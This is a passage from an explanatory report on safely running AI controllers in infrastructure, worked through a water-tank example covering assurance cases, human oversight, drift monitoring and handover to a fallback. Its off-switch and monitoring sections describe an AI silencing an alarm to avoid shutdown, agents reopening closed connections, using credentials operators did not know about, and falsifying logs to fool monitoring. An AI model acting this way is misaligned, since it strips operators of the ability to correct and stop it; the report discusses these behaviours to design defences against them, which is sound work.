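| 8 to 10 metres | Both | 7.2 to 9.8 metres |

Every result lies between 3 and 10 metres, so a tank that starts in that range stays there indefinitely.

The work of verifying a neural network grows quickly with its size. With n neurons and several inputs, there can be up to 2ⁿ combinations of neurons being on or off, which for 300 neurons is about 10⁹⁰. Verification software avoids checking most of them individually by ruling out large groups at once. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used one such method, Reluplex, to verify properties of prototype aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each. Later tools can handle larger networks, especially when the property is narrow. The 2017 proofs covered only what the networks would advise for a given range of inputs. Proving where the aircraft, or the water, ends up also requires a model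 of the physical process.

If the pump is worn and delivers only 7 cubic metres a minute while 8 are being drawn, the water level falls from 3 metres to 2.9 in five minutes. If the level sensor sticks at 6 metres, the network pumps 8 cubic metres a minute, and when only 2 are being drawn, the level rises 60 centimetres every five minutes until the tank overflows. In both cases the proof is still valid for the model, but it no longer applies to the real tank because the model doesn't describe the fault.

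This kind of proof is far from possible for language models. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* describes severe problems of scale and specification. Engineers have to state exactly what they want to prove, and nobody has a formula for interpreting a supervisor's request correctly. The paper recommends limiting proofs to parts and interfaces whose correct behaviour people can define, and writing down the conditions each part assumes.

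### The assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument that leads from evidence to a safety claim and states what each step assumes. It gives the operator a way to combine proofs, trials and inspections, none of which is sufficient alone. Suppose the claim is that, whatever the AI commands, the level leaves its safe range in at most 1 of 2,000 dangerous situations. A case built on a safety gate might look like this:

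| What has to be true | Evidence | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| The gate's rule keeps the level in range | Proof from the tank's equation | The other four rows do not all hold |
| The gate receives the true level | Calibration, and comparison with a separate gauge | A blocked pipe affects both instruments |
| Every command passes through the gate | Inspection of the wiring and network, and attempts to bypass the gate | The vendor later adds a remote connection |
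| The pump obeys the gate | Hardware tests and maintenance records | The contactor welds shut |
| Customers draw between 2 and 8 cubic metres a minute | Years of meter readings | A main bursts |

None of the rows concerns the quality of the AI's decisions. This is the main advantage of basing the claim on a simple verified gate when it can't be based on the AI. The vendor can replace the AI without redoing most of the argument, provided the operator rechecks the third row and how often dangerous situations occur.

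The obvious objection is that the gate's own assumptions need evidence, and the statistical limit applies to them too. The proof in the first row is certain only if the other four rows hold. The probability that at least one of them fails is at most

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄.

If the operator divides the 1-in-2,000 target equally among the four rows, each may fail in only 1 of 8,000 dangerous situations. Showing that by trials alone would take about 24,000 failure-free trials for each row, four times as many as for the overall target.

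Designers can also misjudge their own gates. Before one set of experiments, Xia predicted that at least 90 per cent of adapted attacks would change the gate's estimate of the voltage rise by no more than 0.2 per cent, but only 71 per cent stayed within that limit. Xia made this error while working carefully and looking for weaknesses, so an operator should expect some of its own assumptions to fail as well.

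Even so, the gate's assumptions are usually easier to support than a claim about the AI. Thousands of plants may use the same contactor, so engineers can estimate its failure rate from experience across many plants. Staff can compare two level gauges every minute and repair a faulty one before a dangerous situation arises. An AI largely lacks these advantages, because its failures depend on the situation and an update can change them all.

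For the tank, the gate can support the claim, but it cannot do so where no simple device can measure the danger. When an agent has many software tools, the third row is the hardest to support, so removing tools is likely to strengthen the argument more than running more trials.

The case also has to change with the plant. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends versioning each part's stated assumptions and revising them as the model, its data and its operating conditions change. A new pump would require reviewing the fourth row, and a new housing estate on the same main would require reviewing the fifth.

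## Keeping human operators able to supervise and overrule

The assurance case for the tank's gate doesn't mention the control-room staff. Many operators will want to add them, reasoning that someone watching the screen would stop a bad command. That claim needs evidence too, and much of the evidence is discouraging.

### What a supervisor needs

The safety engineer John McDermid argues in the University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019) that people can override an automated system only if they have enough time, knowledge and skill. The knowledge has to come from outside the system, such as from training or a separate instrument. Otherwise, people may just click "OK" on whatever the system proposes. In infrastructure, operators also need the authority to refuse and a working alternative.

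Someone can approve every pump command and still lack any of these.

| What the person needs | How it can be missing on the tank |
|---|---|
| Information independent of the AI | The approval screen shows the stuck sensor's 6 metres, the same reading that led the AI to ask for full power |
| Time | One person approves commands for 40 pumps, and a new one arrives every 30 seconds |
| Competence | The person has never run the pump by hand and can't tell an unusual command from a wrong one |
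| Authority | Every refusal needs a manager's consent, and the manager is at home asleep |
| A workable alternative | Refusing would leave the pump with no controller, so the person accepts |

In all five cases the log contains a valid approval. Manheim and Homewood describe such arrangements as a veneer of human oversight on an essentially automated process. They accept that a person in the loop can exercise real control, but they expect designers to give specific reasons why the person in their system does so.

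Air traffic control offers a model for giving operators the authority to refuse an AI's advice. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes how controllers who doubt the advice could check with the pilot or a supervisor. If the risk looked high, they could temporarily disable one AI function and return to manual procedures. Supervisors would decide whether to deactivate the whole system. A controller could therefore stop relying on the AI in one sector without first persuading anyone that it was faulty everywhere.

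### Ohio in 2003 and the Boeing 737 MAX

Two well-known failures show what happens when automation leaves people uninformed. In both, the software followed fixed rules that programmers had written and used no machine learning.

On 14 August 2003 the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working at 2:14 pm without warning the control-room staff, who took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was healthy. Between 3:05 and 3:41 three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and disconnected. Other companies phoned to report trouble, but their reports didn't match what the staff saw on their screens. Shortly before 4:06 an overloaded fourth line disconnected, and the cascade that followed cut power to about 50 million people. A US-Canadian task force concluded that the cascade might have been prevented by disconnecting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron in time,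 about 2 per cent of what the blackout eventually cut off. The staff had an hour between the loss of the first line and the cascade, but for most of it they didn't know there was an emergency.

Boeing added software to the 737 MAX that pushed the nose down when a sensor, the only one it used at a time, indicated that the aircraft was pitched too steeply. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings caused the software to push the nose down repeatedly, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manual, so the first crew had no reason to know it existed. After the first crash, pilots received instructions to cut the power to the motors that the software used. The second crew knew how to overrule the software and had the authority to do it. They cut the power, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to correct its trim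 by hand. They restored the power, and the software pushed the nose down again.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why such failures are likely even in a well-run plant. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave operators the ones they couldn't work out how to automate. These are often the hardest tasks, and automation takes away the practice operators need to handle them.

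Manual skill deteriorates first. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, but one who is out of practice overshoots, corrects and overshoots again, and then can't easily tell whether a fault or their own actions caused the swings. Operators usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual even though theirs has declined.

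Operators who have to take over suddenly from an automatic system also lack a feel for the current state of the process. Bainbridge notes that staff who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to see what the process was doing, and a sudden takeover leaves no time for this.

Bainbridge cites studies showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour, so asking staff to watch the screen more carefully isn't realistic. Making staff keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Staff also have no good basis for judging the computer's decisions one by one if the operator installed it because it makes better decisions than they do.

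Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose customers draw 4 cubic metres a minute from the tank, and a leak starts that grows by 1 cubic metre a minute every hour. The AI speeds up the pump to match, and the level stays at 7 metres for eight hours. Then the pump reaches its maximum of 12 cubic metres a minute, and the level falls faster every minute. A person running the pump by hand would have noticed having to turn it up all day. Bainbridge recommends that automatic systems also monitor for such unusual movements, which here would mean an alarm on the pump's speed as well as on the level.

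Bainbridge was writing about the computers of 1983. A modern AI can also handle many of the hard cases, which makes the practice problem worse. Take a plant with 50 faults a year and five shifts. If staff handle every fault, each shift deals with ten a year. If automation handles 45 of them, each shift deals with one. If a better AI handles 49, each shift sees one fault every five years on average, and it will probably be an unusual one. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. This need can go unnoticed for years because the first generation of staff still have the skills they learned before the automation arrived.

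### Complacency in experts

Staff who supervise a system that has worked for months tend to check it less. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on this in 2010 and found complacency in experts as well as novices. Training and instructions didn't reliably prevent it. Complacency was worse when people had other tasks to do by hand, as control-room staff usually do, and it largely disappeared when the automation was visibly unreliable. The most dangerous system is therefore one that is reliable enough for staff to trust but not to run unsupervised, because supervisors won't stay alert for an AI that mishandles the tank once every three years.

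Automation bias is a related tendency to follow a system's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. This suggests that control room operators would be less likely to refuse a wrong command if they had to fill in a six-field form than if they could refuse it with one click.

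Other research suggests that experts are less vulnerable to automation bias than these findings imply. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task. In the studies where experts did tasks similar to their usual work, the bias was much weaker or absent. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found the academy group less prone to the bias. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested teaching decisions. When the AI's label was wrong, experienced tutors were also wrong in 66 per cent of cases, compared with 75.5 per cent for lay people.

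Expertise evidently helps, but 66 per cent is still a poor result. These experiments mostly measure whether an alert person accepts a particular piece of advice during a session. Complacency builds up over months of uneventful work, so an expert who does well in a short test may do much worse on a night shift in their third year on the job.

### Experiments with AI advice

The recent experiment closest to an infrastructure control room used a simulated formaldehyde plant. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, recruited 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, and analysed the results of 87. The first of four groups had ordinary alarms and paper procedures. The second had paper procedures and prioritised alarms, with the less critical ones filtered out. The third had prioritised alarms and on-screen procedures. The fourth had the same setup as the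 third, plus an AI that detected faults early, explained the likely consequences and listed the steps to recover.

In two fairly simple faults, people with the AI reacted and recovered faster than the third group. But they were no less likely to fail at the task, perhaps because few people failed it anyway. The third fault set off a flood of alarms and threatened to overheat the reactor. The AI made no significant difference to errors during this fault, although with 21 people in each of the two groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

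A larger experiment, described in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), tested what happens when the advice is wrong. In it, 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses rated their concern about ten historical intensive-care patients, and the researchers measured how well the ratings separated emergencies from other cases. Participants did 53 to 67 per cent better than without AI when its predictions were most accurate, and 96 to 120 per cent worse when they were most misleading. A fall of 100 per cent means that the ratings no longer separated emergencies from other cases, and a larger fall means that participants were more concerned about the patients who were not emergencies. Some of the cases in which AI misled participants were ones that nurses found easy without it.

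Most of the participants were students, and the study involved patient charts rather than pumps, so the result may not apply directly to infrastructure. But it undermines the common assumption that a person and an AI with different weaknesses will catch each other's mistakes. A supervisor who would have noticed a falling water level when working alone may miss it when the AI has labelled the tank "low risk".

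Experiments with fully qualified staff tend to be small. Eight air traffic controllers, each with more than ten years' experience, took part in a trial of AI advice on keeping aircraft apart, Unmanned Airspace reports. A group that size can reveal design problems, but it can't establish reliability. Even if all eight had caught a planted error, the share of controllers who would miss it could still be as high as 31 per cent (the 95 per cent upper bound). There is even less evidence for electricity grids, where the use of AI advisers in control rooms is at a very early stage, according to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025).

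### A hundred and five alarms

An AI can also mislead its supervisors by raising too many alarms. Suppose a monitor checks a pump every five minutes, and 5 of 10,000 checks, which take about five weeks, coincide with a real fault. The monitor detects 99 per cent of faults and gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of the other checks. The number of alarms is

0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 9,995 ≈ 5 + 100 = 105.

Only about 1 alarm in 21 is real, even though "99 per cent accurate" would be a fair description of the monitor.

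For one pump this means three alarms a day, which staff can manage. For 100 pumps it means 300 a day, or about one every five minutes. If each takes two minutes to investigate, they take up ten hours of staff time a day, nearly all of it on pumps with nothing wrong. CISA warns that AI alarm errors add to the mental load on staff, distract them and can lead to further mistakes. Staff will start to dismiss alarms without checking them properly. If they dismiss half of them this way, they will catch only about half the real faults, even though the monitor detects 99 per cent of them.

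Each of the 9,895 checks without an alarm has only about a 1 in 200,000 chance of hiding a fault. Staff learn from experience that an alarm is probably false and that no alarm almost certainly means no fault, so they have little reason to check the pump in either case.

The number of false alarms matters far more here than a further gain in sensitivity.

| Monitor | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
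|---|---|---|---|
| Detects 99% of faults, 1% false alarms | 5 | 100 | 5% |
| Detects 99.9% of faults, 1% false alarms | 5 | 100 | 5% |
| Detects 99% of faults, 0.1% false alarms | 5 | 10 | 33% |
| Two independent monitors of the first kind, which must agree | 4.9 | 1 | 83% |

Requiring two monitors to agree raises the share of missed faults from 1 in 100 to 1 in 50. That is usually worthwhile if staff then take every alarm seriously, but it may not be for a fault that could kill someone. The 1 in 50 figure depends on the monitors making unrelated mistakes, which they won't if they share a noisy sensor.

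The formaldehyde experiment supports prioritising alarms, with some reservations. In the alarm flood, people with prioritised alarms made fewer errors than those without (p = 0.034) and kept the reactor under control for longer, although they set the cooling less precisely. The researchers made about 30 comparisons between these two groups and found seven significant differences, whereas chance alone would probably produce one or two. In the two simpler faults, prioritisation made little difference.

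### Displays, explanations and practice

An independent display gives staff a way to find out that the AI is wrong. Bainbridge endorses a suggestion to wire the main process readings directly to their own displays and use the computer's screens for detail. No experiment here measures how much this helps people, but FirstEnergy's staff would have benefited from a separate sign that lines were out. In Xia's tests of automatic gates, separate meter readings caught many of the unsafe requests that false data had disguised. The need for independent displays may grow in nuclear power. The American Nuclear Society's *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation* predicts that staff at new reactors will have few physical cues and rely entirely on displays.

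A second gauge on the tank is cheap, but duplicating every reading on a grid would be expensive and give staff even more to watch. It makes sense to duplicate only the few readings that define the safe set. An alarm can then sound when the gauge and the sensor disagree by more than half a metre, since complacent staff may never compare the two.

Explanations are a popular remedy, but the evidence for them is weaker. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people received advice from an AI that was right 75 per cent of the time. They correctly followed or rejected the advice in 61.8 per cent of cases when it came without explanations, and in 66.9 per cent when it came with the fullest ones. This improvement arose only because they followed the AI more often, not because they got better at telling right advice from wrong. Across all versions, they rejected 39 per cent of the wrong advice and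 28 per cent of the right advice. Someone who accepted all the advice would have been correct in 75 per cent of cases. In the nursing experiment, adding notes on the relevant data to the AI's predictions made no significant difference.

An explanation comes from the same system as the advice, so both can be wrong for the same reason, such as a false reading from a stuck sensor. Explanations are more useful to an engineer who investigates afterwards and has time to compare them with other records.

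Regular practice without the AI helps operators keep their skills. Bainbridge suggests that staff take manual control for a short period in each shift, or use a simulator if that isn't possible. A crude simulator can teach how a process behaves, but quick and accurate reactions need a realistic one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training should teach general ways of solving problems as well as fixed responses. An hour of manual pumping a week would be a small burden on the utility and would also test the fallback. This practice should take place in mild conditions with the safety gate on, although mild conditions don't prepare operators for the hard cases.

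The evidence for practice is mostly indirect. It is well established that skills fade without use, but much less clear how much practice a control-room team needs to stay competent to take over from an AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* suggests that training in decision-making, including training specific to AI, can reduce automation bias. However, it compares military academy students with the public, and the two groups differ in many ways besides training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training.

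### Handing over whole tasks

An operator can also divide the work differently, so that staff no longer have to check a stream of commands. On the tank, the AI could choose the pump speed within the gate's limits, while staff decide each morning how much water to hold in reserve and when to allow maintenance. Staff have the time and competence to make these decisions. With TenneT's grid tool, staff similarly choose among several plans instead of accepting or rejecting one. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) break nuclear control room work into the steps by which staff process information, and use these steps to define levels of automation.

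Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which computer assistance made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their workload. Dividing the tasks removes that duplication. But it also carries a risk, because people neglect the automated part most when they have other work to do, according to Parasuraman and Manzey's review. Handing control of the pump speed to the AI is safe only if the gate and the fallback work without anyone watching them, and the task isn't ready to hand over until the operator can confirm that they do.

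### Should every action need a person's approval?

The strongest argument for mandatory approval is that even a poor check catches some errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people stopped 39 per cent of the wrong advice. Approval also makes a named person responsible and keeps staff in contact with the process. Bainbridge adds that the public may not accept high-risk systems with no human component.

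Whether this outweighs the cost depends on the harm on each side. In that experiment, for every 100 pieces of advice, people rejected 9.7 that were wrong and 20.8 that were right. If stopping a wrong action saves W and blocking a right one costs R, approval is worthwhile when

9.7 W > 20.8 R, or W > 2.1 R.

Most safety decisions meet that condition easily. But if the AI were wrong only once in 1,000 times and people rejected advice at the same rates, W would have to be more than 700 times R. In practice, people supervising such a reliable AI would reject far less of its advice, right or wrong, so requiring approval would do less harm but also lose most of its benefit. Mandatory approval therefore suits a mediocre AI better than an excellent one, except where a single wrong action could be catastrophic.

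The main argument against requiring human approval is that nominal approval can be worse than none. An infrastructure operator that counts on staff to catch errors may leave out a gate or a second gauge, and after an accident the blame may fall on a person who had two seconds to decide. Frequent approvals also use up the attention that staff need for the few decisions that deserve it.

Human approval makes the most sense for actions that are rare, slow and hard to reverse, such as closing a water main or changing one of the gate's limits. Staff can think properly about a few of these a day, and the operator can make sure all five conditions hold. For a pump speed that changes every five minutes, an enforced limit gives better protection than asking a person to approve 288 changes a day.

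A utility that does rely on staff approving the AI's proposals can test how well they catch wrong ones. AI Frontiers recommends evaluating people and AI together, on cases where the AI performs well, moderately and badly. The utility could add wrong proposals to simulator sessions and count how many staff refuse. By the 3/n rule, about 30 refusals in a row would show that staff miss at most 1 in 10. The wrong proposals should stay in the simulator, because Bainbridge warns that artificially raising the rate of computer failures in live operation would destroy trust in the system. The live log can't replace these sessions, because a year without a refusal could mean either that the AI made no mistakes or that nobody was checking.

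## Detecting failure in service and taking back control

Supervisors who rarely see an AI make a mistake are unlikely to notice that it is slowly getting worse, so the operator needs automatic monitoring. The operator also needs a quick way to take back control when the monitoring finds a problem.

### What to monitor

| Signal | On the tank | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs outside the tested range | Customers draw 7 cubic metres a minute, but the tests stopped at 6 | Unfamiliar combinations of ordinary values |
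| Falling accuracy | Forecasts of the draw are too low for several hours in a row | Errors that nobody can check until much later |
| Blocked actions | The gate corrects eight commands in a day instead of the usual two | Bad commands that the gate accepts because it shares the AI's false data |
| Unusual commands | The pump changes speed every minute | Harmful commands that look normal |
| Model changes | A recorded situation produces a different pump speed from last week | Changes that affect only situations nobody recorded |

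A blocked action does no harm, but a run of them is an early warning. If blocked actions are independent and average two a day, eight or more in one day would happen by chance about once every two and a half years. The cause of such a run is worth investigating, and may be hot weather, a worn pump or a new version of the model.

Engineers can detect changes in the model by running the same set of recorded situations through it every morning. If an update changes 2 per cent of the AI's answers, a set of 50 situations has a 36 per cent chance (0.98⁵⁰) of missing the change, and a set of 150 has a 5 per cent chance. A language model's answers vary even when the model hasn't changed, so engineers have to compare the range of its answers instead of looking for exact matches.

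The monitoring shouldn't depend on what the AI reports about itself. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that gives its company falsified logs, so the company's monitoring shows nothing wrong. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) lists validating and securing the monitors as a separate practice from monitoring. This guidance is voluntary and aimed mainly at organisations that train and test powerful agents. At the water utility, an engineer could validate the monitor by feeding it a false reading once a month and checking whether the alarm sounds.

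*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends that an AI component report an "unknown" or degraded status when its assumptions fail, instead of passing on a guess. This gives the operator another trigger for a handover, but it doesn't help when the AI is confidently wrong.

### A test for drift

CISA and its partners suggest using statistical process control to monitor an AI that predicts equipment downtime. Factories use this family of methods to detect when a process is moving away from normal. One of the methods, the cumulative sum test, is good at detecting slow drift because it adds up errors that look harmless individually.

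Suppose the AI forecasts the average draw for each hour. In normal service its errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.4 cubic metres a minute. Let zₖ be the actual draw in hour k minus the forecast, divided by 0.4. The test keeps a running total,

Aₖ = max(0, Aₖ₋₁ + zₖ − 0.5),

and raises an alarm when Aₖ exceeds a threshold L. While the forecasts are good, subtracting 0.5 every hour keeps pulling the total back towards zero. If the forecasts become one standard deviation too low, the total climbs by about half a point an hour. A second copy of the test with the sign of z reversed catches forecasts that are too high.

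The threshold determines how long the test takes and how often it is wrong. The figures below are for one copy of the test and assume independent, normally distributed errors.

| Threshold L | Average time between false alarms | Average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 days | 6 hours |
| 5 | 39 days | 10 hours |
| 8 | 2.2 years | 16 hours |

Raising the threshold from 5 to 8 delays detection by six hours but makes false alarms 20 times rarer. A utility with 100 pumps would have one false alarm every eight days instead of two or three a day. In practice, false alarms will be more frequent than in the table because forecasting errors come in runs, as when a hot afternoon affects several hours. Engineers can set the threshold from past data instead of the formula, or test daily totals and accept a longer delay.

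Even a drift test that detects the error in ten hours is too slow to protect the tank. If the pump simply matches forecasts that are 0.4 too low, the level falls 48 centimetres an hour and drops from 7 metres to 3 in a little over eight hours. The limits on the level have to prevent that. The drift test is for showing when the AI needs retraining or less authority, preferably before the next heatwave.

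The test will also be too slow in a crisis. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that AI designed for uncertainty that can be modeled statistically struggles with cascading failures, which go beyond the assumptions used in its training. A check that inputs are within the tested range can react to the first reading outside it.

The response should depend on the signal. A drift alarm could restrict the pump to between 3 and 5 cubic metres a minute and call an engineer, because the cause might be a leak or a faulty meter, and withdrawing the AI would fix neither. A level approaching its limit should start a handover immediately.

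### Why switching off is not always safe

When the tank is at 7 metres, it holds 4 × 50 = 200 cubic metres of water above the 3-metre minimum. If switching off the AI also stops the pump, customers drawing 4 cubic metres a minute use that up in 50 minutes, or in 25 minutes during a heatwave, when they draw 8. This is ample time to switch to a controller that is already installed, but may not be enough to send a technician to a remote site.

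Leaving the pump at its last speed isn't safe either. If it was delivering 9 cubic metres a minute when the AI stopped, the tank's level rises 10 centimetres a minute and reaches 10 metres after half an hour. Since neither stopping the pump nor holding its speed is safe, something has to keep deciding how to run it.

The decision to switch off an AI system may also come from outside the organisation that uses it. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, warns that such a switch could disrupt everyday operations around the world and that organisations need to plan for it. A government that shut down a dangerous model might also disable the pump controller of a utility that had done nothing wrong.

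Cutting a data centre's electricity would be a slow and unreliable way to stop an AI. Colgan and colleagues conclude that US officials could not lawfully do it at short notice, and that on-site backup power kept data centres running when they lost their grid connection in two recent events. An operator that wants to stop an AI quickly should therefore have its own systems refuse the AI's commands.

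### The off-switch problem

Alignment theorists ask whether a capable AI would let people switch it off, since it usually achieves less of a fixed objective when it is off. Suppose the tank's AI has the objective of saving money and saves 40 euros a day, so a week-long handover would lose 280 euros. If the AI can avoid the handover by silencing an alarm, and its objective doesn't penalize this, silencing the alarm is the better action by that objective.

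Rewarding the AI for accepting a handover can create the opposite problem. If the reward is 300 euros, the AI gains by provoking a handover. A reward of exactly 280 euros would make it indifferent, but the right figure changes with the price of electricity and the length of the handover. Theorists call an AI that accepts correction "corrigible". Nate Soares and colleagues, who introduced the term to the field in 2015, wanted such an AI to tolerate being shut down, to avoid deceiving its programmers, and to repair, or at least report, a broken shutdown mechanism. They examined several designs, none of which met all their requirements.

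Russell proposes a machine that is uncertain about its objective and therefore defers to people, but this depends on the person at the switch judging correctly. For the tank, the right decision depends on whether the fallback works. If it doesn't, switching off even a perfectly obedient AI can leave customers without water. The operator therefore needs a working fallback and an AI that does not resist or obstruct the transfer to it. Alignment researchers have mostly studied how AI might resist, while plant engineers have mostly worked on the fallback.

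An AI can learn to avoid handovers even if it has no concept of an off switch. If every handover in training ends the reward, a reinforcement-learning controller learns to avoid situations that lead to one. This is useful when it keeps the water level away from 10 metres, but dangerous if the controller can influence the reading that triggers the handover. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed in 2016 that some learning methods can be interrupted without acquiring this bias, and that others can be modified to avoid it. An operator can also stop the controller from learning while it is in service.

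Agents can obstruct a handover while trying to be helpful. An agent told to keep the pumping service available might treat its closed connection as a fault and reopen it. Colgan and colleagues also report signs that agents in tests have acquired and used credentials their operators didn't know about, so cancelling the known passwords may not lock an agent out. The switch between the AI and the fallback should therefore be in a device that the agent cannot write to.

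### The handover, step by step

The operator sets the triggers for a handover in advance. They might be a level above 9.5 metres, a half-metre disagreement between two gauges, no valid command for 60 seconds, or a member of staff pressing a button. Anyone on duty should be able to start a handover without proving that the AI is at fault.

The pump's local controller then stops accepting the AI's commands and deletes any still waiting in a queue. Asking the AI to stop sending them is not enough. The controller should accept commands from only one source at a time, because two controllers with different targets can work against each other. Staff can cancel the AI's credentials and close its network connection once the pump is under other control.

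Next, the fallback's settings have to match the current state of the plant. Suppose the fallback is a common type of conventional controller that sets the pump speed to

q = K(r − h) + I,

where r is the target level, h is the actual level, K is a fixed number and I is a correction that builds up slowly while an error persists. With a target of 7 metres, a level of 6.5 and K = 4, the first term is 2. If the pump is running at 6 cubic metres a minute, the controller should start with

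I = 6 − 2 = 4,

so that the pump continues at 6 and adjusts from there. Engineers call this bumpless transfer. If I started at zero, the pump would drop to 2 and the level would fall 4 centimetres a minute. If I had been building up unnoticed while the controller was idle and had reached 12, the pump would jump to full power and the level would rise 16 centimetres a minute.

Matching the fallback's first command to the AI's last one is wrong when the AI's command is causing the danger. If the tank is at 9.8 metres and the pump is at full power, the fallback should start by stopping the pump, even if the change is abrupt.

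Staff then confirm that the fallback has control. A message on the screen shows only that the software has switched. The flow meter's reading should change within seconds, and the level on a gauge that the AI doesn't use should follow. If the flow doesn't change, staff need another way to act, such as cutting the pump's power or supplying the area from a neighbouring tank.

A Simplex module can return control to the AI automatically after an ordinary approach to a limit, but after an unexplained failure a person should decide whether to return it. A normal tank level is weak evidence that the AI has recovered, because the fallback produced that level. NIST, NSA and CISA tell organisations to verify and strengthen containment before an agent resumes work. For the tank, engineers might have to correct the cause and the AI might have to pass a day of shadow running before it regains control,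 then stay within a narrow range of speeds for its first week back.

Taking back control depends on a fallback that works when it is needed. CISA's *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology* (2025) tells operators to practise running their systems manually, and to test standby systems, software backups and fail-safe mechanisms routinely. Practice also slows the loss of manual skill among staff. If an idle fallback breaks unnoticed once in ten years on average, and staff test it once a year, it will be broken at about 1 in 20 handovers. Monthly tests reduce this to about 1 in 240.

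### Five minutes to prevent an overflow

Suppose the safety gate has failed and the AI is overfilling the tank. The net inflow is 5 cubic metres a minute, so the level rises 5/50 = 0.1 metres a minute. The handover triggers at 9.5 metres, and the half-metre that remains lasts

0.5 / 0.1 = 5 minutes.

The utility expects to detect the problem in 1 minute, complete the takeover in 3, and close the inlet valve in half a minute. This takes 4.5 minutes in total, and the water stops rising at 9.95 metres. Small changes would use up the remaining 30 seconds.

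| What changes | Time needed | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.5 minutes | 9.95 metres |
| The person takes 4 minutes instead of 3 | 5.5 minutes | 10.05 metres |
| The monitor checks the level only every 5 minutes | Up to 8.5 minutes | Up to 10.35 metres |
| The net inflow is 10 instead of 5 | 4.5 minutes | 10.4 metres |
| A device takes over in 5 seconds | About 1.6 minutes | 9.66 metres |

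The calculation should use the slowest times from realistic drills. If takeover takes more than 3.5 minutes in one drill out of ten, about a tenth of real attempts will end in an overflow. If a dangerous overfilling happens once every ten years, that means one overflow a century. The operator's limit was one overflow in 20,000 years, so the houses below still need the float switch.

Lowering the handover trigger to 9.2 metres adds three minutes but gives up 15 cubic metres of normal storage capacity. Automatic takeover adds nearly as much time without losing any storage, and a rule this simple doesn't need a person's judgement. Staff are more useful afterwards, in deciding how long the fallback should stay in control.

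### When the vendor's model changes or disappears

The operator may have done nothing to cause a handover. *The Model API Is Tier 0 Now* (2026), an engineering blog post on tianpan.co, describes three ways a vendor-hosted model can fail. In an outage, it stops answering, which is easy to detect. In a "brownout", answers come slowly and some requests fail, and automatic retries add to the load. In silent degradation, the model answers at normal speed but slightly worse than before, and only regular checks of answer quality will reveal the decline.

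A deadline handles outages and brownouts the same way. If the pump has no valid command after 60 seconds, the fallback takes over, and nobody has to diagnose the vendor's problem first. The morning run of recorded situations can reveal a degraded model or an update the vendor didn't announce.

It's better to have a contract that forbids unannounced updates. CISA and its partners advise operators to ask where a vendor hosts its models and whether the product can run on the operator's premises, or at least without constant access to the vendor's cloud. An operator can go further and require advance notice of every update, the right to postpone it, and access to the previous version. But an operator that postpones an update may keep running a version with a known security flaw. A utility with several sites can try each update on a test copy and then at one site before the others.

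Falling back on another company's model means switching to a different controller. According to tianpan.co, this isn't equivalent to switching to another of the same provider's data centres. The second model may respond differently to the same instructions, and the operator would need to test it as thoroughly as the first. A conventional controller is less efficient, but engineers already know how it behaves.

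Operators may also have to cut the connection themselves. In July 2026 CISA (2026) and its Australian counterpart published advice on isolating vital systems during a serious cyberattack or crisis. TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation* explains that isolation means disconnecting from third parties in advance and running without reliable internet access, vendors or service providers. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational* reports that CISA wants operators to be able to operate this way for weeks or months. They should also identify their critical customers, set service targets and rehearse manual operation in case isolation fails.

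An AI in a vendor's cloud would therefore be unavailable for the whole crisis, and a fallback that can cover only one night isn't enough. Someone working 40 hours a week covers less than a quarter of the week's 168 hours, so running the pumps by hand around the clock takes at least five people for each post. A local automatic controller avoids most of that staffing.

WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* advises water utilities to map every connection into their OT, including vendors' remote access, and to remove dependencies on office systems that would break isolation. Some of these dependencies are easy to overlook, such as clock synchronisation and network address lookup. An AI installed on site could stop working if it can't reach a server in the head office. WaterISAC also recommends testing a plan for isolating the plant in stages and keeping a paper copy of it.

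### One model at many operators

When many operators depend on the same AI model, the risk to each can look acceptable even though the risk to the region is unacceptable. Suppose 100 utilities each lose their AI on one day in 100. If the failures are independent, an average of one utility loses its AI each day, and the probability that ten or more lose it on a given day is less than one in ten million. If all 100 depend on the same hosted model, they may all lose it together on one day in 100.

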